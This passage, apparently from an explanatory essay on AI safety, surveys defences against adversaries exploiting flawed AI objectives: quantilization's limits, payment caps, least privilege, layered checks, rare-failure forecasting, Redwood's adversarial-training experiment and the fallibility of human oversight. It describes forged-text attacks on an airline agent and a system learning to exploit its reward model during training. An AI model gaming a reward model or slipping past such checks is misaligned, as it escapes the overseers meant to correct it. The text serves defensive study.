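The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a system picks from the top 10% five times in a row, it can make a sequence of actions up to 100,000 times as likely as the staff would. *When to use quantilization* adds that the method is worthwhile only for tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. If the staff's own actions carry a small risk of unlimited harm, the safest course is to imitate the staff. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to stay one when it improves itself or builds another agent.

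Manheim accepts that quantilizers can prevent accidental over-optimisation and stop a system from exploiting others, but says they are "not effective as a defense against exploitative agents". He gives little argument for this, but the airline example shows why he is right. The base distribution describes what staff do in a given situation, and the adversary chooses the situation. If staff honour 10% of forged promises, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions could honour all of them without breaking its guarantee.

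The adversary may also influence the base distribution. A comment under *When to use quantilization* considers a school that picks a teacher at random from those with the best test scores. This works if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake, but that limit disappears if every teacher manipulates the scores as much as possible.

Randomness makes an attack less reliable. If an attack works only one time in ten, a fraudster who spends $1,000 on each attempt will spend $10,000 per success on average. But randomness does very little to stop an attacker who can start new conversations for free, because they can keep trying until one works.

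### Raising the steering cost and limiting the damage

Designers can sometimes make a gap unprofitable without correcting it. In the earlier example, an adversary gained $6,000 from each visit to the gap and spent $1,000 to get there. If the system could pay out no more than $800 without a person's approval, the adversary would lose $200 on each visit. The objective would be as wrong as before, and honest customers with large claims would have to wait for approval.

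Designers can also make inaccurate regions harder to exploit. An airline's agent could look up a colleague's promise in the airline's own records instead of trusting text that a passenger pastes in, so a fraudster would have to break into the records. Limiting the number of conversations per customer would make inaccurate regions harder to find. None of this deters a saboteur who is willing to lose money, and a payment limit is less useful against someone who can collect the maximum thousands of times.

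A stronger protection is a rule that applies whatever the objective recommends. Manheim cites a formal model of safe driving, which is possible because the physics of keeping cars from hitting one another is very well understood. He thinks such rules could extend to less well-understood areas but expects problems. Fair refunds, for example, have no comparable theory on which to base a rule.

FAR.AI's essay argues for relying more on measures like these, which it calls *fault-tolerant alignment*, because progress on making the models themselves robust has been slow. By early 2023, after nearly a decade of work, the best image classifier with a proven guarantee was right on 77.8% of a standard test set when an attacker could change the images very slightly. That fell to 54.6% with slightly larger changes, still invisible to people. The best ordinary classifier scored 91.0% on unaltered images.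 The essay's openly subjective guesses were a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

It mainly concerns AI systems that train or check other AI systems, such as reward models. It borrows from computer security the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving each program only the access it needs. For instance, a system under inspection should not be able to query the tools that inspect it unless its training requires them.

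The essay also recommends using several checks of different kinds. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, the figure is still 10%. FAR.AI warns that attacks often work on more than one model, so the checks should use different methods. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models hardly transferred, which is more encouraging, but the attacks weren't designed to fool several targets at once.

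Another proposal deals with a system that learns to exploit its reward model during training. The designers would periodically return the system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest reward model. The reward model would then only have to avoid being exploited repeatedly in the same way, and a large difference between the two runs would suggest that the system had found an exploit in the first. FAR.AI presents this as a research idea and reports no tests of it.

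Limits on how much a system may spend and whom it may talk to matter most when designers expect its objective to be wrong somewhere but can't say where. Designers can set these limits without first locating the errors.

### Searching for rare failures before release

Designers can also look for a gap before an adversary does. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find rare gaps because ruling them out takes so many trials without a failure, as Kaur showed in 2026. Jones and colleagues (2025) get more information from each trial by estimating how likely the model is to respond to each sampled query with the bad behaviour, even if that chance is tiny. They then extrapolate how the highest of these chances grows with the number of queries, so they can use a small sample to forecast the risk across a much larger number.

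The forecast is closer to a lower limit than an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. An attacker who can send ordinary queries in bulk should do at least that well, and attackers could do better because they don't draw queries at random from ordinary use.

A more direct approach is to pay people to attack the system. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a story-writing system that would never describe anyone getting injured. A language model proposed continuations of a story, and a classifier rejected any that might contain an injury. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, partly with a tool that suggested wording changes, and the researchers trained the classifier on the examples the contractors found.

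On ordinary stories, a cautious setting of the filter cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003% even before the adversarial training, with little loss of quality. The training then roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

Those times measure the attacker's search cost. If a contractor earns $30 an hour, the cost of finding a failure with the tool rose from $6.50 to $13. That increase might be enough to protect a free story generator, but not a system with anything worth stealing.

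Redwood later said that its first public account had been too positive. The project had aimed for a system in which nobody could find a failure, and it had fallen well short. Some failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had not made these any rarer. FAR.AI's essay cites the experiment as evidence that language models remain exploitable after a lot of adversarial training. It also suggests that a truly robust injury classifier could probably be adapted to solve many similar problems, which is a reason to expect that building one would be very hard. Later attempts to retrain KataGo and reward models had much the same result, in that attacks took longer to find but could still be found.

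A search of this kind can still turn an expected gap into a located one, which designers can then weigh up or repair.

### Errors in human judgement

Nearly all of these measures rely on people at some point, to rate an answer, take over a strange conversation or notice that something has gone wrong. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, has argued that human judgement may have the same weakness as the models that learn from it, because it developed in a limited range of situations and may be reliable only in those. He suspects that people's values make sense only in a small range of situations and lead to bad behaviour in much of the rest, which would be a worse problem than a few rare bugs.

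If so, a reward model could predict people's ratings perfectly and still be a bad guide in unusual situations. More ratings wouldn't help, because the ratings would be wrong. Manheim similarly thinks human oversight is unlikely to prevent exploitation any better than people can.

One objection is that people can reason slowly and explicitly, which often lets them notice when an intuition is wrong. Explicit reasoning has also worked in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai replies that intuition and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction, and that some false arguments are extremely persuasive. FAR.AI's essay gives the example of cult members, some of whom have lost their possessions, liberty or lives, even though humans evolved among others who tried to manipulate them.

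This evidence shows that people can be manipulated, but it doesn't show how large the sensible region of human judgement is. The essay notes that experiments on people are expensive, so human errors may simply be harder to find than the errors of a model that anyone can query a million times.

Passing strange inputs to a person is a good defence when people don't make the same mistakes as the model. For example, gibberish that fools a reward model doesn't fool a reader. But forgers design their documents to fool people, so the airline's staff may be no better than its agent at spotting a well-made forgery unless they check the records.
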